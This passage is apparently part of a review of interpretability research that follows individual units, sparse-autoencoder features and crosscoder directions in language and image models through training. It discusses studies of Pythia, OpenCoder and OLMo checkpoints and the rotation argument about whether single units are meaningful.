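A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most studies of individual units look at the MLP blocks in transformers, which have thousands of hidden units per layer. Several developers have released checkpoints from throughout training along with the finished model, so researchers can trace how a unit changes without training a model themselves.

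### German units that fade

Most of the 229 German units that Quirke and colleagues found in Pythia 70M distinguished German from English only briefly. They appeared together around checkpoint 10, when the model also acquired most of its general ability to predict English and German. Their F1 scores then fell steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15. This pattern resembles the rise and fall of class selectivity in image networks.

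Pythia's checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Its developers saved the model at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. If Quirke and colleagues number all of these in order from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 15 is step 5,000. The fall would then take several times as many steps as all the training before it.

A unit's F1 can fall even if its German signal stays the same. Suppose a unit's activation averages +1 on German text and −1 on English, and is normally distributed around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.6. A threshold at zero then gives an F1 of 0.95. If the unit starts responding to other features as well and the standard deviation doubles, the F1 drops to 0.80, although the gap between the means is unchanged. Quirke and colleagues describe the early German units as "quickly repurposed", which could mean either that the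 German signal shrank or that the units began to carry other signals too. Plotting each unit's mean activation on the two languages would show whether the German signal shrank.

It is also unclear what these units did for the model, because ablating them one at a time can miss the effect of a signal that many of them share. Quirke and colleagues measured ablation effects only at every tenth checkpoint, which leaves just one measurement near the peak. Ablating all the German units together at checkpoint 10 would show whether the model was using them as a group.

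One plausible reason so many units pick up the language early is that it is a simple feature that improves many predictions. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on artificial text that preserved only how often single tokens or pairs of tokens occur. The models became better at predicting this text early in training, then became worse. This suggests that they learn simple frequencies first and only later rely on longer patterns. While a model is learning which tokens are common, information that a text is German helps it predict nearly every token.

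### A unit that keeps its German signal

Unit 669 in layer 3 had the highest F1 of all and kept its signal. Its score reached 0.90 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, after most of the other German units had weakened. The unit carried nearly complete information about German long before the model depended on it much. Ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

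F1, like the share of variance, does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations, so some of the 25-fold increase may come from a larger signal. The rest must come from changes in how the network uses that signal.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input and which the model finally converts into predictions. Quirke and colleagues divided the unit's influence into a direct effect, through what it adds to this total, and an indirect effect, through how it changes what later layers compute.

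To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the activations of all later layers. They then ran it again with unit 669 ablated and the stored activations in place, so the ablation could not change them. To measure the indirect effect, they stored the later layers' activations from a run with the unit ablated and inserted them into a run with the unit intact.

Both effects became large during training. The direct effect raises the probability of common German tokens. Quirke and colleagues compared 188 frequent tokens from each language and found that the unit's output strongly favoured the German ones and had almost no effect on the English ones.

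### Predictions that come to depend on the unit

The indirect effect is clearest for trigrams (three-token sequences). Quirke and colleagues studied 189 German trigrams that the model predicts well, but much worse when unit 669 is ablated. To check that the trigrams themselves were responsible, they placed each one after 20 random tokens chosen from the most common German tokens.

The model learned almost all of these trigrams around checkpoint 10, when it also learned the German units. Before checkpoint 30, ablating unit 669 barely affected the model's predictions of the trigrams. The effect then grew gradually until ablation more than doubled the loss on them, although the intact model's predictions barely improved over the same period. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because the model had learned both parts separately before connecting them.

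They suspect that the connection reduces interference. A model that stores a great many trigrams in a limited number of units may partly activate one of them on unrelated text, and requiring German text would prevent some of these errors. A small example shows how this could happen without improving the trigram itself. Suppose a later unit receives an input t, which is 2 when the trigram's first tokens are present and 1 on English text that resembles them. At first the unit computes

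max(0, t − 0.5),

which gives 1.5 on the German trigram and 0.5 on the English text. Later it also receives a signal G, which is 1 on German text and 0 on English, and computes

max(0, t + G − 1.5).

The unit still gives 1.5 on the trigram but now gives 0 on the English text. If an experimenter sets G to 0, the response to the trigram falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The unit now depends on the German signal, but this helps only on other text. Measuring the unit's false activations on English text before and after checkpoint 30 would test this explanation.

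Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams because ablating unit 669 affected them strongly, mainly through later layers. These trigrams therefore can't show how common such circuits are, and some increase in dependence towards the end of training was to be expected. However, the growing effect on German text in general doesn't depend on how the trigrams were chosen.

### The learning rate and other limits

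Quirke and colleagues suggest that learning-rate warm-up might partly explain the burst around checkpoint 10. Pythia's learning rate starts very small and rises steadily over roughly the first 1% of training, or about 1,400 steps. The weights hardly change at first and then change much faster, so many features could appear at about the same time even if they are otherwise unrelated. If the checkpoints follow the numbering above, the burst falls within or close to the warm-up.

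Training the same model with a warm-up several times as long would test this idea, because the burst should then come later. Warm-up better explains why German units appear together than why most of them fade.

The study covers one 70-million-parameter model and one pair of languages, and all the text comes from the European Parliament. Because English was the only comparison, a unit that responds to any language other than English would score as well as one that responds only to German. Testing the units on Dutch or French would distinguish these two kinds of unit.

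### Grammar units that stay while their readers change

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found more persistence in larger Pythia models. They studied how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys". They followed Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, and ten training runs of a model with 410 million.

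The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of sentence pairs at that point and 94.8% at the end. To find the units responsible, Yao and colleagues estimated how strongly each unit's activity at the subject pushed the model towards the correct verb. They ranked the units by this estimate and counted how many from the top they needed to control at least half of the model's preference between the two verb forms, both when they ablated the units and when they replaced the units' activations with those from the sentence with the other subject.

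The number of units needed fell from hundreds to a few dozen, and most of those few dozen stayed in the group. In Pythia-1B, the group shrank from 42 units at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, all of which had been among the 42. Twenty of them were still in the group at step 50,000, and 18 at the end of training. The model has about 131,000 MLP units, so random groups of this size would have almost no overlap. The smaller models gave similar results, with a median overlap of 85%.

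These comparisons start at step 8,000, after the models had learned agreement, so they do not show how many of the units that first carried the signal kept it. Two of the smaller models again needed many more units after sudden rises in their training loss, which suggests that a disturbance can undo some of the concentration.

The persistent units did change their role. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb. In Pythia-1B, a head in layer 15 carried most of this information early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The highest-ranked units gradually switched from the layer 15 head to the layer 13 head. As with unit 669, the effect of a unit's signal depended on connections that kept changing after the unit acquired the signal.

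### Units that leave and return

Researchers find much more turnover when they count every unit that responds strongly to a feature, rather than only those with the largest causal effect. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed units in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained mostly on code, through 35 checkpoints and two trillion tokens.

The features were 169 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop. For each element, Wilam compared a unit's average activation on prompts where the token plays this role with its average where the same token occurs elsewhere, such as in a comment. He divided the difference by the unit's ordinary variation and called the top 5% of units (7,373 of 147,456) the element's carriers. When he repeated the measurement at the same checkpoint with a second set of prompts, the two sets of carriers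 overlapped by about 84%, so only turnover above 16% counts as real change.

For 16 elements, Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar largely determines. The model learned most of what it would learn about these tokens within the first 4% of training, but its dependence on the carriers kept growing. The table shows how much more the loss rose when he removed the current carriers than when he removed the same number of random units.

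| Tokens seen | Extra loss from removing the carriers (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 |

A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss, and 0.40 nats corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct token by a third.

For each of the 169 elements, the group of units that carried it kept changing until the end of training. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, compared with 5% expected by chance. Removing the old carriers from the final model did not clearly do more damage than removing random units.

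Units that left a group often came back. In 57% of 18 million departures, the unit returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for similar units that had also been outside the group. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In most departures, the unit's response fell by more than the difference between the two sets of prompts, so these were not small movements around the 5% line. Wilam concludes that each element has a lasting pool of suitable units, and that the units carrying it at any moment are a changing sample from this pool.

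A unit's departure does not always mean that its raw signal has shrunk, because the ranking divides that signal by the unit's ordinary variation. Over training, the raw response fell for 148 of the 169 elements, while the response relative to ordinary variation rose for 144. As with the share of variance, a unit can rise or fall in the ranking partly because of changes in its activity that are unrelated to the feature.

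Wilam considers five possible causes of the turnover. He finds most support for the idea that many different sets of units can do the same job and that training moves among them. This explains why predictions remain stable while the units that carry the information change. Random noise in training probably causes the movement, but pure random drift should continue at a steady speed, and the turnover slowed even though the learning rate was constant. The theory also predicts slower change for features that are common in the training data, but Wilam found no such relation.

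Yao and colleagues may have found so much more persistence because they chose units by their influence on the model's answer. A unit can respond strongly to a Python element without affecting any prediction. Pythia's learning rate also falls during most of its training, which could make its units more stable. Wilam saw slower turnover when OpenCoder's learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same moment. Group size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Wilam found similar turnover when he kept only the top 1% of units. Researchers could repeat both studies on the same model, using both ways of choosing units.

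### Facts, shared units and post-training

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many separate groups of units. They tested both models on 906 simple facts and associations, such as which country has Paris as its capital. At each checkpoint, they ranked units by how much each raised the probability of the correct answer and compared the top 1% with the top 1% at the next checkpoint.

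The overlap figures are intersection over union (IoU). In OLMo-7B, the overlap peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000, when the groups shared about 19% of their units, and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000, when they shared about 9%. By chance, they would share 1%. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the overlap reached 44.2% by the end, so the groups shared about 61% of their units.

The comparison suggests that a model's design affects how long its units stay important, but the two models also had different training data and training lengths. The decline in OLMo-7B may partly reflect checkpoint spacing, because the late checkpoints seem to be further apart than the early ones, and Wilam found that turnover looks larger over longer gaps.

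After this initial training, or pre-training, developers put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, among other things. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the units of three families of mixture-of-experts models by the size of their contribution on different kinds of text. The rankings were more stable during post-training, when the median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.997 or 0.998, than during pre-training, when it was between 0.842 and 0.939.

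If importance followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 would mean that only about 55% of the top 1% of units remained in the top 1% at the next checkpoint. At a correlation of 0.997, over 90% would remain. Post-training therefore seems to leave most units about as important as they were, though it is usually much shorter than pre-training, so units have less time to change. A unit whose rank is stable may also respond to different features than before.

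Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights and found that 1–5% of units consistently activated on the same inputs as a unit in another model. They called these units universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such units through training. The share of universal units rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next (over 90% in the last two layers).

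This is some evidence of persistence, but Nandan and colleagues tested whether a unit still had a counterpart, not whether it still responded to the same inputs. Correlating each unit's activations with its own activations at the earlier checkpoint would be a more direct test. Their first checkpoint is also a quarter of the way through training, long after the German units in Pythia had appeared and disappeared.

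### A model built to make units easier to follow

Language models often represent features as combinations of units. Researchers usually look for these combinations with a separate tool, the sparse autoencoder, but the combinations it finds at one checkpoint may not match those it finds at another. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the language model itself.

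In all but the last two layers, the models keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 values in the layer's output and set the rest to zero. This restriction is introduced gradually over the first fifth of training. Because each layer's output goes into the residual stream, a position such as 894 in one layer connects directly to the same position in the next, so researchers can follow it through the layers as well as through training.

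Takahashi and colleagues measured selectivity by the entropy of a unit's average responses to different tokens,

H = −Σ p_d · log p_d,

where p_d is token d's share of the unit's total response. The entropy is low if a few tokens account for most of the response. It was between 6 and 7 in the restricted layers, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary model. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 6.5 is what a unit would have if it responded equally to about 670 of the 32,000 tokens and not at all to the others, and 9.4 corresponds to about 12,000 tokens.

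The most selective units in the last restricted layer became more selective during training, as shown by a drop in the layer's lowest entropies. The design probably contributes to this, because a unit that the model sets to zero on most tokens can respond to fewer of them. The part of the drop after the first fifth of training, by which point the restriction was fully in place, would be better evidence of learning.

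Takahashi and colleagues' main example is unit 894, which became selective for the token "work". During the first 1,000 of 20,000 steps, it responded selectively to this token only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. The unit therefore kept its early signal as the signal spread. The higher layers did not necessarily learn the signal separately, since the residual stream may have passed it upwards. The researchers chose this unit because it was selective in the trained model, and one unit chosen this way cannot show how many others lost an early preference.

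The design makes the model less capable. In the larger of the 24-layer models, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It is uncertain whether units in ordinary language models develop the same way.

### The order from easy to hard features

None of these studies tests whether single units in language models first encode an easy feature and then a harder one. Belrose and colleagues showed that whole models learn simple statistics before complex ones, but this is only weak evidence about any particular unit.

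*Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found that individual units in OLMo-2 become specialised for benchmark tasks during training, some for every task and others for only a few. Units informative about MMLU, a set of exam questions, also tended to be informative about ARC, another such set, with a correlation of 0.86. How informative a unit was about either set was almost uncorrelated with how informative it was about a set of common-sense questions. These results show when units acquire information about difficult tasks, but not which simpler features the same units encoded before.

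Wilam came closest to testing the order in which units encode features. He predicted that a model would build the simplest detector first, so the first units to carry information about a Python element would respond to its token and only later to its grammatical role. But the groups of units carrying this information were already well defined at the first checkpoint, 1,000 steps into training, so he could not observe how they formed.

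One of his later measurements does suggest that carriers came to depend less on the exact token and more on its role. OpenCoder uses different tokens for "for" at the start of an unindented line and "for" after an indent, although both begin a loop. At the first checkpoint, the two tokens shared 44% as many carriers as two measurements of the same token would, and this figure rose to 59% by the end. The overlap also increased for the other 11 elements that have two such tokens. But it could have grown because new units replaced old ones, without any unit moving from the easier feature to the harder one.

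The German trigrams show a similar order. The model first learned to continue a trigram regardless of the language, and later its continuation depended on both the trigram and the language, which is a more complex condition. Quirke and colleagues note, however, that these trigram features do not correspond to single units, so this change took place in combinations of units.

Researchers could test this directly with Pythia's early checkpoints. For example, the easy feature could be whether the latest word is a plural noun, and the hard one whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Using sentences in which the two are independent, researchers could check whether the units with the strongest early signal about the latest noun later have the strongest signal about the subject, as one would expect from the 64-unit network.

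## Is a single unit the right thing to follow?

The units that carry a feature can keep changing while a network's predictions stay the same. Some researchers conclude that features are represented by directions, meaning weighted combinations of units, and that how any one unit changes during training is partly accidental.

### The argument from rotation

Each input puts a layer of 64 units at one point in a space with 64 axes, one for each unit. A feature's direction is the line between the layer's average activity with the feature and its average activity without it. The direction may run along a single axis, but it can equally involve many axes.

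The next layer takes in only weighted sums of the activations. Let h be the list of activations, w the weights of a readout and Q a rotation of the space. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h.

Rotating all the activations and the readout's weights in the same way would leave the output unchanged. The output therefore doesn't depend on which axes are used, so a history measured along the original ones may reflect an arbitrary choice.

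A layer with two units shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose an easy feature E and a hard feature H each take the value +1 or −1, and the units are (eE + qH)/√2 and (eE − qH)/√2. During training, e grows from 1 to 2 and q from 0 to 1. The table gives the raw variance due to each feature, first along the units' axes and then along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Easy, early | Easy, late | Hard, early | Hard, late |
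|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turned axis 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned axis 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Along the units' axes, both easy units took on the hard feature and kept the easy one, as in the 64-unit network. Along the turned axes, the same layer with the same training history developed the two features in separate places, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Only the totals are the same on both sets of axes, with 4 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one at the end. The objection therefore doesn't affect results about whole layers, such as the easy feature's larger share of the variance, but results about single units need a further argument.

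### Components that develop in order

In their poster *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Vision Sciences Society meeting, May 2026), Chen and Bonner compared single units with directions in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They computed the principal components of the fully trained network, then projected each epoch's activations onto them to see when each component emerged.

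The principal components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance converged gradually, and some did not settle until the final epochs. The theory of deep linear networks predicts this order. Individual units showed no such order and did not divide clearly into early and late developers. The result held when Chen and Bonner added a spatial constraint that made units with similar functions cluster. They conclude that principal components, not units, are the natural basis for studying how visual features develop.

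The contrast shows that units don't line up with the components. But a unit that mixes many components combines some that develop early with some that develop late, so all such units will look much alike, as would random directions. To find out whether the units' axes are arbitrary, one would also have to compare the units with random directions.

Using the components' final directions to measure them at every epoch can also make small components seem to develop later than they do. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and both are fully learned after one epoch, but further training rotates their directions by 10 degrees. Along the large feature's final direction, the early signal correlates almost perfectly with the final one. Along the small feature's final direction, the early signal mixes the small feature, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and the large one, with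 a standard deviation of 1.74, so its correlation with the final signal is only 0.49. The small feature would seem only partly learned, even though only its direction had changed. Training a new linear readout for each component at each epoch would avoid this problem.

Principal components can also be arbitrary. If two independent features have equal variance, every rotation of the pair fits the data equally well, so principal component analysis may return two mixtures of the features.

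### What the rectifier does to the axes

Rotation may make no difference to the readout, but it matters whether the rotation comes before or after the rectifier, because the rectifier acts on each unit separately. For example, if two units have incoming sums of 1 and −1, the rectifier turns these into 1 and 0, and a 45-degree rotation then gives 0.71 and −0.71. If the same rotation comes first, the sums become 0 and −1.41, and the rectifier turns both into 0, so the signal is lost. The only changes of axes that give the same result before and after a rectifier are reordering the units, multiplying them by positive numbers, or both.

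This matters for learning because each unit's own activity determines whether the gradient reaches its incoming weights. In the earlier example with the target x₁ + x₁x₂, a unit's weight on the easy bit created the signal from which it learned the hard feature. A rotated axis has no on–off switch of its own, so it cannot control the gradient in this way. The training method can also single out the units, since Adam rescales each weight separately, while plain gradient descent treats all directions in weight space alike.

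The reply justifies treating units as special because computation happens in them, but a feature can still be spread over many units. It also doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, which has no rectifier of its own.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions in the layer do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and counted how many different concepts at least one unit detected. They then rotated the axes at random and counted again. The count fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if meaningful concepts lay along most directions, as some earlier researchers had thought. It also fell steadily when they rotated the axes gradually.

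The rotation removed no information, because undoing it would let the network classify every image exactly as before. The test therefore shows that the units match concepts people have names for much better than random directions do, though not necessarily better than every other set of directions. Random directions are a weak comparison, because in a space of 256 axes each one mixes nearly all the units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each. The test also used a finished network. Rotating the layer at each checkpoint would show when during training the units begin to match these concepts better than random directions do.

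A similar comparison could test the link between early easy signals and final hard signals in the 64-unit network. Let θ be the angle between the early direction of the easy feature and the final direction of the hard one. Over random axes in a space of n dimensions, the correlation between the two raw variances is

(n · cos²θ − 1) / (n − 1).

For 64 units and perpendicular directions, this is −0.02, so if the two directions don't overlap, a clear positive correlation among the real units would mean that their axes are not arbitrary. The correlation could still come from differences in scale between units.

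### Units that recur in different networks

If training aligned units with arbitrary directions in activation space, a unit in one network would rarely have a close counterpart in another. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for such counterparts in models of very different sizes. They ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every MLP unit in one model with those of every MLP unit in the other. They kept two units if each was the other's best match, and called these units Rosetta Neurons.

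The models came from four families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. The number of shared units grew as

shared units = c · Nᵅ,

where N is the number of units in a model, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that the number rises while the fraction falls. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units, a factor of 50. With α = 0.6, the largest would have about ten times as many shared units as the smallest, but the fraction would be only a fifth as large. Image models followed a similar rule.

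The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the remaining units stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends by competition among features for a limited number of units. In their account, every network represents the most useful features in much the same way, with one unit each. It represents less useful features in mixtures that differ between networks. Larger networks have more features with their own unit, but the number of features in mixtures grows faster.

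Mutual best matches can still be poor matches. But untrained networks produced very few such pairs, and their number did not rise systematically with size, so the method alone does not create the trend. The comparison is between finished models of different sizes, not stages of training. Still, it suggests that neither side of the dispute is right about all units. Some units have a role that recurs across training runs, but they are a minority that shrinks as networks get larger.

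### Directions in an image network

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, by Fel and colleagues, follows directions that need not be perpendicular. They fitted a dictionary of 10,000 directions to the penultimate layer of their ResNet-50, about five times as many as the layer has units. The dictionary describes the layer's response to each image as a sum of these directions with non-negative weights. Each weight is the value of one feature.

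They measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network it becomes readable:

K = 1 − (average over layers of the information that a linear readout recovers about the feature).

A feature readable from the first layers has a low K. The simplest features included sky, sea and lines, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs. An analogous score, averaged over training epochs instead of layers, measures how late in training a feature becomes readable from the penultimate layer. The two scores had a correlation of nearly 0.5, so complex features had a moderate tendency to emerge later.

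Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance by its average contribution to the network's class scores. Simplicity and importance were unrelated after the first epoch but became linked during training. Average complexity over all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it fell as training went on. Important features became readable at earlier layers, which Fel and colleagues compare to sediment settling.

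The first of these results excludes any feature that the network learned early and then lost, because the dictionary comes from the final network. For the results on sedimentation, Fel and colleagues fitted a new dictionary at every epoch. This includes early features, but it does not establish that the important features at epoch 10 are the same as those at epoch 90. Average complexity could fall because individual features moved to earlier layers, or because simpler features replaced complex ones at the top. The complexity measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear readout to recover, which Fel and colleagues say is clearly false early in training.

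### Dictionaries for successive checkpoints

For language models, researchers usually fit such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations h from a large set of directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h + bᵢ),

rebuilt h = c + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input, uᵢ contains the weights that detect it, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most strengths at zero. The method assumes that a layer's activity is a sum of directions and that only a few of them are active on each input.

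In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) linked the dictionaries of successive checkpoints by starting each autoencoder from the trained one of the previous checkpoint. Feature 12 in one dictionary then develops into feature 12 in the next, much as a unit keeps its number during training. They applied this mainly to Pythia-410M.

Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens, such as "century", existed even in the untrained network, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Some features that first represented one token later represented a different token or a broader concept. Even after a feature's meaning had settled, its direction, and therefore the coordinates that carry it, kept changing until late in training.

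The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step changes them little if the learning rate is small enough, but most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Starting each dictionary from the previous one also favours continuity, because training may leave an old direction roughly where it was even if another would work as well. Xu and colleagues report that, in control experiments, the convergence of features was not due to this starting point. They assigned each feature's meaning by hand from the inputs that activated it most.

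Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by how well their activation strengths correlated over 20,000 tokens. In each model, they found about 50 features that stayed matched through most of training. By step 1,000, these features already activated on similar inputs to those at the end of training, but their directions were almost unrelated to their final directions.

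The later directions mattered to the finished model. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions of these features in Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). Removing a similar number of comparable but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges of the two removals overlapped. In Pythia-410M, the two removals raised the loss by 0.52 and 0.14 nats, and the ranges were clearly separate.

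Matching features across separate dictionaries is risky because the dictionaries can differ even if the model does not. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random seeds when each input could use 64 features, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that more training data reduced the fraction of unstable features in a GPT-2 layer, but the fraction levelled off above zero. A feature that seems to disappear between two checkpoints may therefore still be in the model and only be missing from the second dictionary.

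Stecher and colleagues' autoencoders may be especially prone to this because each trained on 256,000 samples, whereas the smallest training set in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* contained 10 million tokens. The persistent features are less doubtful than the births and deaths, because they had to appear independently in several dictionaries.

A small reconstruction error also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes autoencoders that reconstructed their data with very low error even though only a small minority of the true features had their own directions. Dictionary directions can therefore be partly arbitrary, which is the same objection raised against units in the rotation argument.

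### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It sees the activations of every checkpoint on the same input, computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature, and rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint t with that checkpoint's own directions:

rebuilt h(t) = c(t) + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(t).

The vector dᵢ(t) can change direction during training, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, the penalty on unnecessary activity shrinks the length towards zero.

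Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the untrained network and later decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help a model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 sampled features that a language model rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing (correlation 0.31).

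Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 would have to be present in at least 20 of those 21 to pass 60%. The directions of most features still changed a great deal. They were almost perpendicular before and after step 1,000, and they kept turning after that, but more slowly.

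A dictionary fitted after this turn would miss most of these features in the earlier network, because projecting activity onto a perpendicular direction gives zero. Reading an earlier state with later output weights can mislead in a similar way. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues took Pythia-1B's last hidden state at step 1,000, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model's output weights from that step gave "is" a higher score than "are", while those from the end of training scored "are" higher for the same state. They also found that the output weights of Pythia models reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly steps 570 to 1,600), which includes the time when Ge and colleagues saw directions turn.

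Crosscoders also make the strong assumption that a feature responds to nearly the same inputs whenever it is present, because each feature has one strength per input for all checkpoints, apart from a threshold that can switch it off at some of them. If a direction first responds to the word "woman" and gradually widens to all nouns for people, a crosscoder has to represent the change as one feature fading and another appearing. The long lifetimes show that many features last, but not how often the meaning of a direction changes.

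This affects how to read the results of *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), which trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three families of language models. For each feature, the paper estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, and divided this effect among the checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a detector for the word ending "-ans" had 53% of its total effect at the checkpoint for 1 billion training tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. For a feature that detects plural nouns for people, the figures were 2%, 68% and 30%.

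In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages similarly gave way to features shared between languages. Bayazit and colleagues see a shift from specific tokens to grammatical categories and then to more universal concepts. This easy-to-hard order is expected, but the crosscoder cannot show whether an existing detector widened or a new one replaced it.

### Questions for units and questions for directions

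Each method holds something fixed so that it can follow everything else.

| What researchers follow | What they hold fixed | What they can see change |
|---|---|---|
| A single unit | Its place in the network | The inputs it responds to |
| A component of the final network | Its direction | The activity along it |
| Separate dictionaries, matched by activity | Roughly, the inputs a feature responds to | Its direction |
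| Dictionaries that start from the previous one | The feature's number | Its meaning and direction |
| A crosscoder | The inputs a feature responds to | Its direction and strength |

To find out whether the same part of a network learns an easy feature and then a harder one, researchers need to follow units. They can identify the same unit throughout training without any matching, so they can see whether it starts responding to more inputs or stops responding altogether. They can also check whether it was active on an input and so received a learning signal from it. A crosscoder cannot answer this question, because it treats a large change in what a feature responds to as the replacement of one feature by another.

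Finding out whether a network keeps a feature requires following directions in activation space, not just single units. When the units that carry a feature change, records of single units, such as Wilam's for elements of Python, cannot show whether one lasting direction moved across those units or several different signals replaced one another. A crosscoder could help to distinguish these cases. Following directions can also reveal a feature that no single unit carries strongly.

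Researchers could combine the approaches by training a crosscoder on MLP units, instead of on the residual stream, and measuring how many units each direction involves. If the direction has weights d₁ to dₙ on the units, this number is

(Σ dⱼ²)² / Σ dⱼ⁴.

The effective number of units that a feature's direction is spread over is 1 when the direction lies entirely on one unit, and 64 when it is spread evenly over 64. If this number stays near 1 and the unit stays the same, following that unit is enough to follow the feature. If the number is large, or the main unit keeps changing, the feature can last through training even though no single unit carries it throughout.
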